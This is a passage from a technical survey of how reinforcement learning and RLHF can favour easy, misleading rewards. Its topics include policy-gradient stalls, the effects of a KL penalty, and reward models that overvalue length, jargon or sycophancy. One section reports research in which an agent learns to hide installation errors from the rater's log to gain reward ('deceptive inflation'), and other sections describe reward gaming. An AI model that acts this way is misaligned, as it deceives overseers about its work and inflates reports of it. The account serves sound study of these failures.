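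Removing either condition removes the problem. Schaul and colleagues did this by giving each situation its own parameters, by training on data from a random policy, and by using supervised learning, where the model is given the correct answer every time and learns fastest where it performs worst. They suspect that ray interference causes some of the plateaus in Atari training, but stress that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus.

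A small bonus near the start is another easy part of the objective, and it can delay learning of the rest in the same way if collecting it interferes with the longer skill.

Language models show a similar pattern when they train on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers only. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 256 problems that it almost never solved, mixed with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off and ended up solving fewer of them than it did after training on the hard ones alone. Mixing in still easier problems made the result worse. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related effect, in which learning to solve some problems makes the model less likely to solve others. The reward was accurate in both studies.

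### Is this only poor exploration?

These agents may have explored too little, in which case a better search would have found the larger reward. This probably explains most of the failures in DeceptiCoins and the distractor chain.

Better exploration can greatly reduce the number of episodes an agent needs when the reward lies at the end of a long series of correct moves. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) analyses a problem that takes N such moves. An agent that explores by taking occasional random actions needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes. An agent that draws a random but plausible estimate of the value of its actions, and follows it for a whole episode, learns the best policy within 2N episodes on average. For N = 20, that is 40 episodes instead of about a million.

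Devidze proves a similar result for a simplified learner on the chain without the distractor's reward. With the count bonus alone, the learner needs 1,240 steps. Without any added reward, the theorem gives more than 500,000 steps on average. This second figure looks wrong, because its proof counts only one route of each length to the goal, although a wandering agent has many. By the corridor formula, an agent wandering on this chain reaches the right-hand end first about two times in three. The bonus still helps, but by much less than the theorem implies.

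Insufficient exploration is a poor explanation for Flower and Invest, because both agents had already tried better behaviour and training moved them away from it. The Flower agent scored more when it was slower, and the untrained Invest agent was already dealing with all three bankers.

An agent can fail to learn from good experience even when that experience is still in its training data. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, used a task in which even a tiny step to the left earns the reward. DDPG trains one network, the critic, to estimate the value of each action, and then shifts the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. About 1% of the runs ended with a policy that always went right, even though one action in ten was random and rewarded steps therefore kept appearing in the data. These agents remained stuck when Matheron and colleagues let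 an optimal policy collect the data instead. Their critics' estimates were flat around the action they were taking, so the policy had no direction to move in.

That task has no misleading reward, and the mechanism is specific to one family of algorithms. But agents commonly seem to find better behaviour than they learn. In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) found that the best experience agents generated was two to three times better than what their learned policies achieved. Some of that gap may be luck, since the best of many attempts will be better than the average.

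The kind of exploration matters too. Qu and colleagues tried two standard ways of making a language model's outputs more varied: a bonus for keeping its choices uncertain, and a looser limit on how far an update can raise the probability of a rare success. Neither made noticeably more of the hard problems solvable, and the outputs became increasingly random. When they instead gave the model the opening of a written solution on some attempts and let it continue from there, it learned to solve more of the problems without the help.

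Exploration bonuses are also added rewards, so they too can mislead. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues found in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that such bonuses bias the agent and can do harm when it has few samples to learn from.

Finally, an agent can get stuck even when its gradient contains no sampling error. Shang and colleagues prove one such case for mediocre outputs, and *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) gives another simple example. An agent moves up a grid three squares wide, one row per step, choosing only whether to go left, right or straight on. The left side gives a reward of 2 and later 5. The right side first gives a reward of −1, then 15 and later 20. Going left all the way earns a return of about 34, and going right all the way earns about 142.

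The gradient is nevertheless zero for a policy that always goes left. It measures the effect of changing one choice while the policy stays the same everywhere else. If the agent steps right at the start, it incurs the penalty of 1, and the unchanged policy then takes it back to the left, too late for the reward of 2. No single change improves the return, although changing every step would quadruple it.

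Starting some episodes on the right-hand side of the grid would solve this. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (2025) notes that the policy gradient is guaranteed to reach the best policy if every state has some chance of being the starting state, but can otherwise get stuck on a worse one. Adding episodes from the usual start under the same policy would not help, no matter how many were run.

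## Why policy optimisation favours rewards that are easy to reach

On that grid, the gradient was exactly zero because the policy stayed on the left-hand side. A language model gives every possible answer at least a small probability, so its gradient is rarely exactly zero, but it can still point mostly toward answers the model already tends to give.

### Probability times advantage

Give each possible output y its own adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, and let the policy produce y with probability

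π(y) = e^θ(y) / (the sum of e^θ(z) over all outputs z)

Raising the logit of y by a tiny amount δ raises the probability of y by π(y)(1 − π(y))δ. It lowers the probability of every other output z by π(z)π(y)δ. If V is the policy's average reward, these changes together alter V by

δ × π(y) × (r(y) − V)

The last factor is the advantage, A(y), from the policy gradient. Gradient training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on V, so the logit of y grows at the rate π(y)A(y). Shang and colleagues derive this rule for outputs whose features, the fixed lists of numbers that describe them, are orthonormal. This means that each list, treated as a vector, has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, so learning about one output doesn't directly move the logit of another.

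Under this rule, a high reward counts only in proportion to how often the policy already produces the output that earns it. The calculation averages over every possible output, so sampling error does not cause this effect.

Take three kinds of output, with an average reward of −0.818 at the start:

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Growth rate of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
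| Best | 1 | 0.001 | 1.818 | 0.0018 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.618 | 0.1618 |
| The rest | −1 | 0.899 | −0.182 | −0.1636 |

The best output has the largest advantage, but the mediocre output's logit grows about 89 times as fast because the policy produces it 100 times as often.

We can follow a whole run by treating the rest as a single bad output and measuring training time as the step size multiplied by the number of steps. At first the bad output loses probability to both of the better ones, and the best output rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 600. By time 34 the mediocre output has 99% of the probability. The best output's probability then falls for a long time, to about 1 in 120,000, before it begins to recover. The best output becomes more likely than the mediocre one only after more than 600,000 units of time, which is over six million steps at a step size of 0.1.

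If the mediocre output earned −1 instead of 0.8, the best one would take the lead after about 300 units. Halving the best output's starting probability roughly doubles that shorter wait and quadruples the longer one. (Spreading the 0.899 over many different bad outputs makes things worse, because the best output then loses probability from the first step.)

This is a pure case of misled learning, because a training run of any ordinary length would end at the mediocre output even though the reward ranks the outputs correctly and the gradient is exact.

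### What the theorem guarantees

Shang and colleagues prove that the stall can be arbitrarily long by bounding the time needed to come close to the best possible reward in two cases. Let p be the best output's starting probability. When the mediocre output gets its accurate, middling reward, the time is at least a constant times p^(−14/13). When it gets the same low reward as the bad outputs, the time is at most a constant times p^(−1). The gap between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks toward zero.

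In the proof, the mediocre output's logit initially grows so much faster than the best output's that the best output's probability falls, and it keeps falling at least until the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre output. By then the average reward has risen almost to the mediocre output's reward, so that output has almost no advantage left. The best output still has an advantage, but its probability is tiny, so every term in the gradient is close to zero and the policy shifts toward the best output slowly. If the mediocre output's reward is low instead, its advantage is negative throughout and probability moves directly to the best output.

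The theorem's guarantee applies only to a narrow range of starting policies. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, it requires the bad outputs to have between 4% and 8% of the starting probability in total, and the best output to start below about one in a million. The policy must therefore already give the mediocre output more than nine times in ten. The example in the table starts with the mediocre output at 10%, so it follows the growth rule but falls outside the theorem. The guaranteed ratio between the two times also grows very slowly, becoming ten times larger only if the best output starts ten trillion times rarer. These are only bounds, though, and the real delay can be far longer, as it is in the example.

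Shang and colleagues also simulated less extreme cases with five outputs. The mediocre output had an initial probability of 50%, and the best had 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy still moved to the mediocre output first and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best output was initially less likely. The same happened when they estimated the gradient from samples.

The theory makes three simplifications. The policy is a linear softmax, so each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas a neural network also changes its features as it learns. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. There is only one prompt, so the theory leaves out how learning on one question can help or hinder learning on another.

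### Stepping stones and dead ends

Real outputs overlap. If φ(y) is the list of features for y, the logit of y grows at the rate

the sum over all outputs z of π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two outputs have similar features and negative when they are opposed. Each output now pulls on the logits of its neighbours as well as its own.

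When the mediocre and best outputs have opposed features, any update that moves the policy toward the mediocre output also moves it away from the best one. Shang and colleagues prove a larger lower bound on the delay in this case. For some starting policies, the average reward never reaches the mediocre level, although the policy could in principle produce the best output almost every time.

Similar features have the opposite effect. If the overlap is large enough (greater than the squared length of the mediocre output's features, but less than that of the best output's), learning the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely, and there is no trap. With a very large overlap, giving the mediocre output a low reward would be a mistake, because the policy would learn to avoid it and would never come to favour the best output.

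Whether an easy reward misleads a policy depends partly on what else improves as the policy learns to collect it. A proof with one wrong line presumably has more in common with a correct proof than a confident evasion does. Schaul and colleagues found the same kind of coupling between two skills that share a parameter, though here the coupling can help as well as hurt.

### Which scoring mistakes matter

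The growth rule also works against the argument that learned rewards mislead, because it makes many of a reward model's mistakes harmless.

Under exact training, the policy's average reward never falls, so an output that scores below the starting average can never gain probability through its own reward. In the example, a reward model could score bad outputs anywhere below −0.818, in any order, with little effect on where training ends. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign, and they discounted benign ranking errors when they compared 13 reward models.

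Errors on improbable outputs are benign too, for a while. The exact condition is that the wrongly scored outputs together start with a probability of at most

2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest scoring error, B is the greatest length of any output's features and T is the training time. Under this condition, the policy stays within ε of the policy that correct rewards would have produced. With features of length 1, each extra unit of training time makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller. Even the short run in the example lasts about 300 units, so the guarantee covers only the beginning of training. The growth rule gives a more useful estimate. An output that starts with a probability of one in a million and an advantage near 1 needs roughly a million units of training time before its probability rises sharply. In practice, a run that samples a few hundred thousand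 answers may never produce it.

Some reward errors help. If the mediocre output is truly worth 0.8, scoring it at −1 is a large error, but it cuts the time needed in the example from more than 600,000 units to about 300.

If the middle output is instead a worthless answer, such as a fluent reply that avoids the question, and the reward model wrongly gives it 0.8, training proceeds exactly as before and the policy stalls at that answer. Checking only the top of the reward model's ranking would not reveal the error, because the right answer still gets the highest score. Shang and colleagues obtain this result from their theorem by swapping the true reward and the proxy.

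This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that a learned reward can mislead a policy without changing the optimum. For this to happen, the false reward has to exceed the policy's current average reward, and the policy has to produce the worthless answer much more often than the right one. Neither condition can be checked from a reward model's overall accuracy.

### Partial credit for half of a task

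Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They added the same pair of instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One such pair required the answer to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The true reward was 1 for following both instructions and 0 otherwise. They trained the model either on this reward or on partial credit, which gave 0.5 for each instruction followed.

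With partial credit, the model learned to follow only the easier instruction in this pair, while all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. Both schemes tended to work when the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, as with "include exactly 13 numbers" and "put each word on a new line". Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, showed the same contrast on different pairs.

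However, the advantage of all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the case where it taught both instructions, it did so in only about half of the runs, and in the others the model learned neither. If the model never happens to write a fully correct answer, every answer scores 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. Partial credit avoids that problem but can lead the model into the trap.

A large difference in starting difficulty doesn't always create a trap, either. In two other pairs, one instruction started out much easier, but the model still learned both quickly under partial credit. Under all-or-nothing reward, it learned both instructions in one of these pairs but not in the other. The instruction to start with a verb interfered with learning the alphabet rule, but not with learning an instruction to count from 10 to 50 in multiples of seven. Differences in how much the instructions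 overlap might explain this, but the experiment didn't measure overlap.

Shang and colleagues also hand-picked the pairs, trying several for each model and reporting ones that showed typical behaviour. The results therefore establish that partial credit can mislead a language model, but not how often it does.

One response is to change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which a model that almost never solved the full task did better when it was trained first on partial credit and then on all-or-nothing reward.

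### Rewards that barely distinguish likely answers

The growth rule also implies that the policy barely changes when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, because all the likely outputs then have advantages near zero. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect using the reward variance, which measures how widely scores spread over the policy's current outputs. They prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound at least tenfold.

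A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still have low variance, because it may give nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong, provided the inaccurate model gives a high score to some truly good output. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, since the variance depends on what the policy tends to write.

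In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and treated a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. Five trained proxy rewards correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own outputs. A sixth proxy kept every ranking from the true reward but squeezed the scores together. The researchers put all six on the same scale and measured the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. This gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with overall accuracy. Although the sixth proxy was perfectly accurate, it raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate ones.

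For the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the true reward. Over longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner when training used the proxies, and sometimes fell.

High reward variance makes training fast, but doesn't necessarily improve the true reward. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy, and policies trained with it made the largest gains on the score it assigned. Because the model was inaccurate, those gains didn't carry over to the true reward. If a reward model separates likely answers sharply by some superficial feature and only faintly by quality, the policy will learn the superficial feature first.

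A policy can get stuck on a mediocre output for a long time even if its reward variance is high at the start. In the three-output example, the initial variance is 0.295 when the mediocre output earns 0.8 and only 0.004 when it earns −1, yet the run with the higher variance takes about 2,000 times as long. Its variance falls close to zero later, once the policy produces the mediocre output nearly every time.

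### Goals that are already nearly met

Many training runs add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Making answers shorter is usually much easier than making them correct. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a policy has nearly mastered the easy reward but that reward keeps its full weight.

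GRPO, a common method, samples a group of answers to the same question and adds up the rewards for each. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's advantage. Suppose four answers to a hard question are all wrong, with length scores of 0.96, 1, 1 and 1. They all get the same reward for correctness, so dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the difference in their length scores. The slightly longer answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, the same as if one answer had been wrong and three right.

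A variant called GDPO standardises each reward separately before adding them, so a small difference in length can cancel out the reward for correctness. If the only correct answer is also slightly longer than the others, it gets +1.73 for correctness and −1.73 for length. These sum to zero, so the policy learns nothing from that answer.

Wang and colleagues keep the separate standardisation but multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s measures how close the reward's average is to its maximum and γ sets the strength of the correction. In the last example, with γ = 0.75, the factor for correctness is 0.81 and the factor for length is 0.03. With these factors, the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.3.

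They trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on correctness and length, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, of which AIME24 is the hardest. The accuracy column shows the average over all four sets.

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME24 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
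| Reweighted, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

The reweighted model wrote answers of almost the same length as the GRPO model but got many more of them right. If their length scores were also similar, the reweighted model would score higher on the reward that GRPO was training on, so GRPO's result looks like misled learning. But these figures are averages over test problems, which can hide differences in the length scores, and each figure for a trained model comes from only two or three training runs.

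The correction didn't fully remove the problem. On AIME24, even the reweighted model fell well below its starting accuracy. The method also assumes that the distance to a reward's maximum represents room to improve, which may be false if the maximum is unreachable. It doesn't guarantee that an easy goal will stay satisfied after its weight drops.

### Losing a good answer that the model already had

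All of these traps seem to occur only when the best answer starts out rare. Capable pretrained models often start with a fair chance of giving the right answer, which should protect them. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that this isn't always enough.

Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best answer. For any target ε up to 1/64, they construct a single-prompt problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts. They then train the model with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, using exact gradients and a separate logit for each output. During training, the number of attempts grows exponentially in 1/√ε, as does the number of training steps needed to get within ε of the maximum reward. The average reward rises the whole time the best answer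 is becoming less likely, so the reward curve doesn't reveal this decline. They call it coverage collapse.

Sampling a few answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score would find a best answer.

This worst-case result shows that such problems exist but does not show that they are common. The guaranteed shortfall in reward is also only ε, which is at most 1/64, with rewards of at most 1. But when a learned reward scores a bad answer nearly as high as a good one, a small shortfall in the learned reward can be a large shortfall in the true reward.

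Huang and colleagues prove that the collapse occurs even when a KL penalty pulls the policy toward a starting model that often gives the best answer. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to come within ε of the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak begins to pull strongly only after the best answer has become exponentially rare.

### The policy that the KL penalty asks for

Even if training never stalls, the KL penalty can itself leave the policy favouring an easy answer. With the penalty, training maximises the average over the policy's outputs of

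r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is the starting model. To find the best policy, consider moving a little probability from one output to another. At the optimum no such move can help, which requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every output. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two outputs a and b, the constant cancels:

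π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

In this formula, how often the trained model gives an answer always depends on how often the starting model gives it. If two answers earn the same reward and the starting model gives one ten times as often as the other, the fully trained model will too.

In the three-output example, the best output starts out 100 times less likely than the mediocre one and earns 0.2 more reward. At β = 0.05, this reward difference multiplies the best output's relative probability by e⁴, or about 55, so the mediocre output remains about 1.8 times as likely, however long training continues. At β = 0.02, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best output ends up about 220 times as likely as the mediocre one. The two end up equally likely at a β of about 0.043.

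This complicates the test for telling the two failures apart. At β = 0.05, the policy often gives the mediocre output, which the reward model scores at 0.8, although the best output scores 1. The policy looks misled by those scores alone, but training hasn't stalled, because the penalty has changed the optimum. Always giving the best output has a penalised score of 1 − 0.05 × ln(1,000), or about 0.65, and always giving the mediocre one has 0.8 − 0.05 × ln(10), or about 0.68. More training wouldn't help, so anyone comparing the policy's behaviour with the wanted behaviour should include the penalty in both scores.

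Lowering β moves the policy away from the mediocre answer, but it can also move it toward a bad output that the reward model overrates. Suppose the starting model also gives a worthless output once in a billion attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 1.5. At β = 0.05, the fully trained policy gives this output only about 2% as often as the best one. At β = 0.02, the policy gives it about 72,000 times as often as the best one.

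Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy for coverage collapse, which is to apply a strong penalty but periodically reset the reference to the latest policy. Each round makes a small, easy improvement, and the improvements add up. They prove that if every round comes close enough to its own optimum, then for most prompts the best answers never fall below half their starting probability. On the problem where REINFORCE fails, a version of the method with resets needs a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. Some training recipes, including DeepSeek's, already reset the reference.

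When each round is solved exactly, t rounds with penalty β produce the policy

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(t × r(y)/β)

which is the optimum for a single run with a penalty of β/t. Each logit now grows in proportion to its reward, and the probability factor that caused the trap has gone. (Razin and colleagues note that a method called natural policy gradient would also remove the flat regions in theory. But it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the language model has parameters.)

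However, resets gradually remove the anchor to the starting model. With β = 0.5 in each round, the best output overtakes the mediocre one in round 12, and the worthless output that scores 1.5 overtakes them both in round 14. A real run might never sample an output that starts with a probability of one in a billion, which would delay or prevent the takeover. But if the policy does sample it, the improved optimiser will follow the reward model's mistake as efficiently as it would a correct score.

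## How reward models come to pay for easy, misleading features

The last example assumed that the reward model overrated a worthless output. A real reward model could do so for four reasons. The raters may like the wrong thing, or they may be unable to see everything that matters. Many different rewards may fit their comparisons equally well. The network may also predict quality poorly and rely on a visible feature that usually accompanies it. All four problems can persist no matter how many comparisons of the same kind people supply.

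### Raters who like the wrong thing

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from the raters' choices through the reward model to the policy. They take a prompt that contains a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Since the KL-penalised optimum multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β),

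odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m₁ / m₀

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Sycophancy rises on this prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Under a strong penalty, the condition comes down to which group has the higher average reward. Under a weak one, a few very high scores can decide the matter. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Every correcting answer scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the rest score 3. Agreeing answers score only 0.3 on average, and at β = 2 training reduces agreement to 17%. At β = 0.5 it raises agreement to 58%. (A starting model that almost never agrees has some protection, because its odds begin near zero.)

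The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from comparisons of one with the other. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the data are unlimited and the network can represent any reward, then the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). When that average is positive, the reward model will give agreeing answers higher rewards on average. A larger network wouldn't help, because the reward already matches the raters' choices.

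Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing this bias. If they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correcting answer 99% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds of choosing agreement are about −0.09, so the reward model gives correction the higher reward on average. When no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the raters' bias guarantees a biased reward only if it is large relative to the fitting error.

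The reason raters would prefer agreement is less clear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeable answer may feel more supportive, or that the rater may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

They tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each factual question with a wrong suggestion from the user, they had a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, sampling several answers from an ordinary model and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with more samples. On the other prompts, which were the majority, it made sycophancy rarer. Because the language model was told which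 kind of answer to write, the scores don't measure how likely a policy is to produce either kind.

Raters can also make systematic errors that don't reflect a preference. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish three causes of wrongly high rewards: systematic labelling errors, features that happen to correlate with quality in the data, and outputs unlike anything in the data. They illustrate each with small networks that complete Sudoku grids, where the true reward depends on whether the finished grid is valid.

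In the experiment on labelling errors, a reward model was trained on a million grids, of which 500 were invalid but labelled valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other grid did. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on test data from the same source, yet it accepted all of 1,000 other invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

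### Raters who cannot see everything

Sometimes raters want the right thing but see only part of what the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, a failed installation with hidden errors is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, but an empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure will value the empty log at −0.6, compared with −5 for a visible error. Hiding errors is worse behaviour, yet it gets a higher learned reward as long as the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below five in six. In simulations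 of their own version of this task, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where their theory predicted.

Their general result starts from a simple identity. A policy's apparent return, as the raters estimate it, is

apparent return = true return + overestimate − underestimate

A policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best. It must therefore have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimate deceptive inflation, as with the hidden errors. They call the smaller underestimate overjustification when it comes with a loss of true return. For example, an agent overjustifies if it fills the log with details that the rater would rather not read, because the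 rater might mistake a silent success for no attempt.

The theorem assumes that the agent's behaviour fully determines what the rater sees, and that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, given what they believe happened. Both failures are changes in which policy is optimal.

Raters can also overlook something that is right in front of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a rater picks one answer over another as

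default + attention × true difference in reward

The default includes habits such as preferring a familiar format. An answer that is better by 3 would normally win 95% of comparisons. If the difference is hard to notice and attention is only 0.1, it wins 57%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.3. Suppose the worse answer also has a format that adds 0.5 to its log-odds. Raters will then pick it 55% of the time, and the reward model will give it the higher reward. Checking how well the Bradley–Terry formula fits the comparisons won't reveal this problem, because a consistent format preference fits the formula perfectly.

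When raters pay closer attention to some pairs than others, the learned reward can rank responses wrongly even if most raters choose the better response in every pair. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time each, but they attend closely when comparing B with C and choose B 88% of the time. A reward fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons ranks B first, because the strong preference for B over C outweighs the weaker preferences for A over both.

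Xing looked for traces of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers. If a single set of scores explained the votes, the log-odds around a loop of models (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero. They need not if attention varies. Loops with nonzero sums accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically clear but small, and pooling different voters and prompts can also create such loops. Xing assumes that raters fall back on cues that take little effort to judge, and these data don't test that assumption.

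### Comparisons that many rewards fit

If people saw everything, chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and compared every possible pair of outcomes, their choices would determine the return up to an added constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. Lang and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Skalse and others.

Reward models learn from a limited set of comparisons. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, a reward for quality and a reward for length can both rank every pair correctly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes the general point that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives.

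Pang and colleagues' third route shows what can happen with inputs that the reward data don't cover. Every grid in one of their reward data sets ended in 1. The resulting reward model wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. Reinforcement learning then pushed the average reward above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of the grids were valid.

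The same thing happened with real text. Pang and colleagues rewarded a summariser for staying faithful to its source articles, using a reward model whose training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). More than 90% of the summaries it produced were at most two tokens long, which left little room to contradict the source.

Even complete data sometimes fail to determine the reward. In the installation example, success produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons reveal only an average value for the two. A reward that gives an enormous value to success with errors suppressed could therefore fit all the raters' choices. Lang and colleagues told the learning system exactly what the raters believed. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, this led to the right one in three, though they attributed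 one of those three to luck.

Xing proves a similar result for attention. Any proposed reward can fit the observed choices under some set of defaults, so choices alone can't separate what raters value from what they notice. But this result depends on leaving the defaults unrestricted. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the text is generated, one can use data to identify the factors behind the intended preferences and separate them from the spurious ones. Whether this works in practice depends on whether real text satisfies such assumptions.

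### A noisy judgement and a visible correlate

Even if raters want the right thing, see everything and compare a wide range of answers, the reward model can still reward length, because it has to predict the raters' choices from an imperfect estimate of quality.

Let true quality q have variance 1 across the training answers. The reward model measures q only with noise, as z, which is q plus an independent error of variance 1. It measures the answer's length exactly. Length has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with q, because longer answers tend to be better. The raters judge by q alone.

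Least squares can replace the Bradley–Terry fit here. As Liu and colleagues explain, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. When the features follow a normal distribution, this regression gives the same weights as least squares, apart from their overall scale.

The best weights for predicting q satisfy

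2 × (weight on z) + 0.5 × (weight on length) = 1

0.5 × (weight on z) + 1 × (weight on length) = 0.5

The numbers on the left are the variances and covariance of z and length, and those on the right are their covariances with q. The solution gives the noisy reading a weight of 3/7 (about 0.43) and length a weight of 2/7 (about 0.29).

Padding an answer by three units of length raises its learned reward by 0.86 but doesn't change its true quality. To get the same increase in reward without changing the length, the policy would have to raise the answer's true quality by two units, or two standard deviations.

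Yet the weight on length is not a fitting error. The model explains 57% of the variation in quality with it and only 50% without it. More comparisons would not change either weight, but a more accurate reading would. If the error in z had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the weight on length would fall to about 0.06 and the padding would add only 0.18 to the reward. If z had no error, length would get no weight.

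Length is also valid evidence of quality as long as answers resemble those in the training data. If the features follow a normal distribution, picking the highest-scoring answers from such a set raises true quality, on average, by as much as it raises the learned reward. Length becomes misleading when a policy changes it without changing whatever usually comes with it.

Several findings fit this account. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models' scores have tracked response length regardless of content since RLHF was first used on language models. Their scores can also be a very noisy measure of quality. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than guessing on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style.

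The regression would also give length a negative weight if longer answers were usually worse. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models preferred shorter answers on mathematical reasoning. It also found that adding a sycophantic opening phrase to randomly chosen test answers cut a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 on unfamiliar data.

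Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the idea in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They then compared the choices of four reward models with majority votes from three people on 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models favored answers with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people, if anything, slightly disliked them (−0.12).

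Reward models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. Reward models scored the sycophantic answer higher about as often as people preferred it, so this bias looks more like one learned from raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The jargon result is consistent with jargon being a correlate of what raters prefer, since it had a slight advantage in ordinary data, where it may accompany expertise, but none when only the jargon changed. However, the two data sets had different raters, and a feature may be easier to notice and dislike when it is isolated.

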